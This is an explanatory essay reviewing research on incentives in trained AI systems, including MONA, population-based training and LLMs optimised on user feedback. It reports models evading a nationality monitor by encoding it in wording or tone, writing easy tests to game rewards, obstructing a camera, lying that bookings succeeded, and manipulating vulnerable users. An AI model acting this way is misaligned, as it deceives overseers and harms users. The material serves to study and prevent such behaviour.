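Suppose the half click from polarisation arrives only on the user's next visit. At q = 0.6, a recommender that learns only from clicks on the present visit compares 0.6 for sport with 0.4 for politics, and shows sport. With the same users, a recommender that learns from both visits compares 0.6 with 0.9, and shows politics.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the training method alone can make this difference. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it.

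One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point in the present round and subtracts one point from the next. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers set the algorithm to optimize only the present reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

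They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that cooperate consistently score better in these comparisons, so their behaviour spreads. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards had not changed. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a deliberately bad prediction makes a later quantity easier to predict.

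Even without population-based training, Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. It therefore estimated about the same reward for both moves.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. A simulated reader's interest in a topic rises whenever the recommender puts that topic at the top, and readers who dislike the top article come back less often. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones and changed readers' interests faster and further. When the two kinds were equally accurate, those with population-based training caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it, which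 suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the opportunity to influence readers. Readers' interests change in this simulation whatever the recommender does, so the evidence concerns how much they change.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collected the benefit of each investment. This brought cooperation in the game close to its ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

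These experiments mainly test whether training finds the higher-reward policy, but they also show that value of control cannot determine whether a trained system will act on an incentive. Within each environment, the rewards and rules were the same for every method, so any value of control calculated from them was also the same, yet the behaviour differed. One could object that population-based training optimises performance at the moment of comparison, and that the utility node should represent this. In that case, an analyst who knew only the reward function would have drawn the wrong utility node.

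### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards on all later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead adjusted each action using only the reward for its own step. That reward can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, but the forecast must not depend on the action's real consequences.

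They prove that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary system does. They informally explain the term as meaning that an agent could gain by controlling a variable directly, which fits value of control better, but the theorem uses the definition from *Agent Incentives*.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two training methods in three settings, using the same supervision for both.

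In the loan setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matches nationality every time but matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A model that knows nationality at the second step can therefore be about 30 percentage points more accurate than one that relies on cash flow.

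Models with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, and the models' performance fell sharply. The definition of a response uses this kind of forced change, so the result shows that the decisions responded to nationality. In one example, the model described a Welsh teacher's finances more doubtfully when the researchers relabelled her as English.

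With the one-step method, the models did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing nationality made no difference. Knowing nationality at the second step was as valuable as before, but the first step gained nothing by passing it on. The experiment therefore bears on value of information, which was the same in both systems even though only one acted on it.

Training can miss a reward. In one experiment in the same setting, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid nationality in the wording instead of stating it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this limited what it tried during training.

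In the coding setting, the model writes test cases and then a program that has to pass them. The first step rewards correct tests but does not check whether they cover the whole problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy. The programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The one-step method earned less reward but produced better programs. However, the researchers initially told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned.

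The last setting is a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera sees the block there. A program that first obstructs the camera can push in both blocks and earn 2 points, less a small penalty for each step. In the main experiment, the researchers computed the policy instead of relying on trial and error, so a failure to discover the trick cannot explain the results. The program pushed in one block when it had a horizon of one step and accurate approval, but it obstructed the camera when the horizon was long enough.

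All three comparisons test whether behaviour follows the objective used in training. They support instrumental control incentives as a guide to behaviour, but in small settings that the researchers built to include the problem. A further experiment shows how easy it is to get the objective wrong. When approval for a rewritten loan application came from running a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision, the model again encoded nationality, this time in the tone of the text.

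The method does not stop a single action from exploiting the reward, such as writing a program that just returns the expected answers. It also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it may reduce performance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains why the method needs both of its parts. A short-sighted learner can still stumble on a trick that earns reward immediately, and a far-sighted learner can work towards influencing its own approval.

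### When users supply the reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case closer to the recommender, in which the people a system can influence also supply its reward. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered four kinds of use and had 128,000 different openings.

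Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or theft, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure about doing something risky, it left out the dangers. When a booking tool failed, it told the user the booking had gone through. In the booking case, a path runs from the reply through the user's belief to her rating, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on her belief. Similar changes appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

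In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, and the model had background descriptions from which it could recognise them. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to treat the others appropriately.

A simplified calculation shows how little the model had to gain from identifying vulnerable users. Suppose 2 per cent of users give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement, and the rest only to good advice. A model that cannot tell them apart gets a thumbs-up 98 per cent of the time by always giving good advice, while one that can tell them apart gets a thumbs-up every time. The value of information about which users are vulnerable is therefore 0.02 thumbs-up ratings per conversation. The experiment did not measure this value, but it suggests that a value this small can be enough for training to produce the harmful policy.

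Changing the training data helped only partly. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear.

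Training did not teach the model to exploit every opportunity for manipulation. The researchers expected longer conversations to give it more scope to manipulate, but training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method.

Williams and colleagues mainly tested whether training finds a policy that exploits its users, and it did in short conversations with simulated users. They concede that one setting is unrealistic because users in it enjoy the result of taking harmful advice. The model's written reasoning sometimes described manipulating users, but they do not treat this as proof of intent, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

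### Information that models do not collect

A system may also fail to use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models apply their abilities to a goal in the prompt. Their score compares a model's actual performance with random choice and with the best it could do using the abilities it shows on separate subtasks:

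goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

If random towers average 15 cm, and a model can build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one, its score is two thirds. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

The researchers gave eight models tasks with three to five blocks, and ran each task 30 times. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four readings would halve the error.

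Every model took fewer measurements when it needed block heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and then built suboptimal towers. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it.

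This bears directly on value of information, because further readings would have improved the models' choice of blocks, and the models could take them but often did not. The experiment tests how close a system comes to the best policy within its abilities. It does not fully separate this from what training rewarded, because developers may also have trained the models to be brief or finish quickly, and measuring less could serve those goals while working against the goal in the prompt. The models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems.

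### Opportunity and ability

Several studies from 2026 separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers therefore tested an agent's basic abilities before changing its environment. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour, but changes that left the difficulty the same did not. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. The study concerns ability and the quality of the policy, and does not measure value of control or value of information.

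*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring efficacy (how far a model's manipulation changes what people think and do) separately from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques). Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Efficacy bears on whether a system can carry out a manipulative policy. Neither measure is a value of control, because neither gives the model's gain from setting a person's beliefs directly.

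*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to studying the gain from an available action. It gave language-model agents realistic tasks in which a shortcut that broke an instruction could help them succeed. The agents rarely took it. Making the shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, increased violations more than raising the stakes of the task did. This suggests that incentives partly cause the behaviour, although the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The test does not measure value of control, because the agents could already take the shortcut, but it does show that agents often don't take a useful action that is available to them.

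### Applying the diagrams to real systems

Of these experiments, only the one-step training method began with a proof about a causal influence diagram. Carey, whose thesis is entirely theoretical, asks why so few researchers have used the incentive concepts in practice. One reason is that an analyst has to know a lot. To use a path-specific objective to stop a recommender from manipulating preferences, the designers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or an account of how preferences would have developed without it. Most leading systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

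A theorem that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024 implies that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it performs well across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. An auditor might then be able to extract a causal diagram from the agent. Carey points out that real systems do not cope with every change, and that what they have learned may be spread across millions of weights. The theorem also covers only what happens under interventions. Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive requires nested counterfactuals, so an auditor might be unable to measure it even with access to everything the agent has learned. Carey thinks researchers will need either extra assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.
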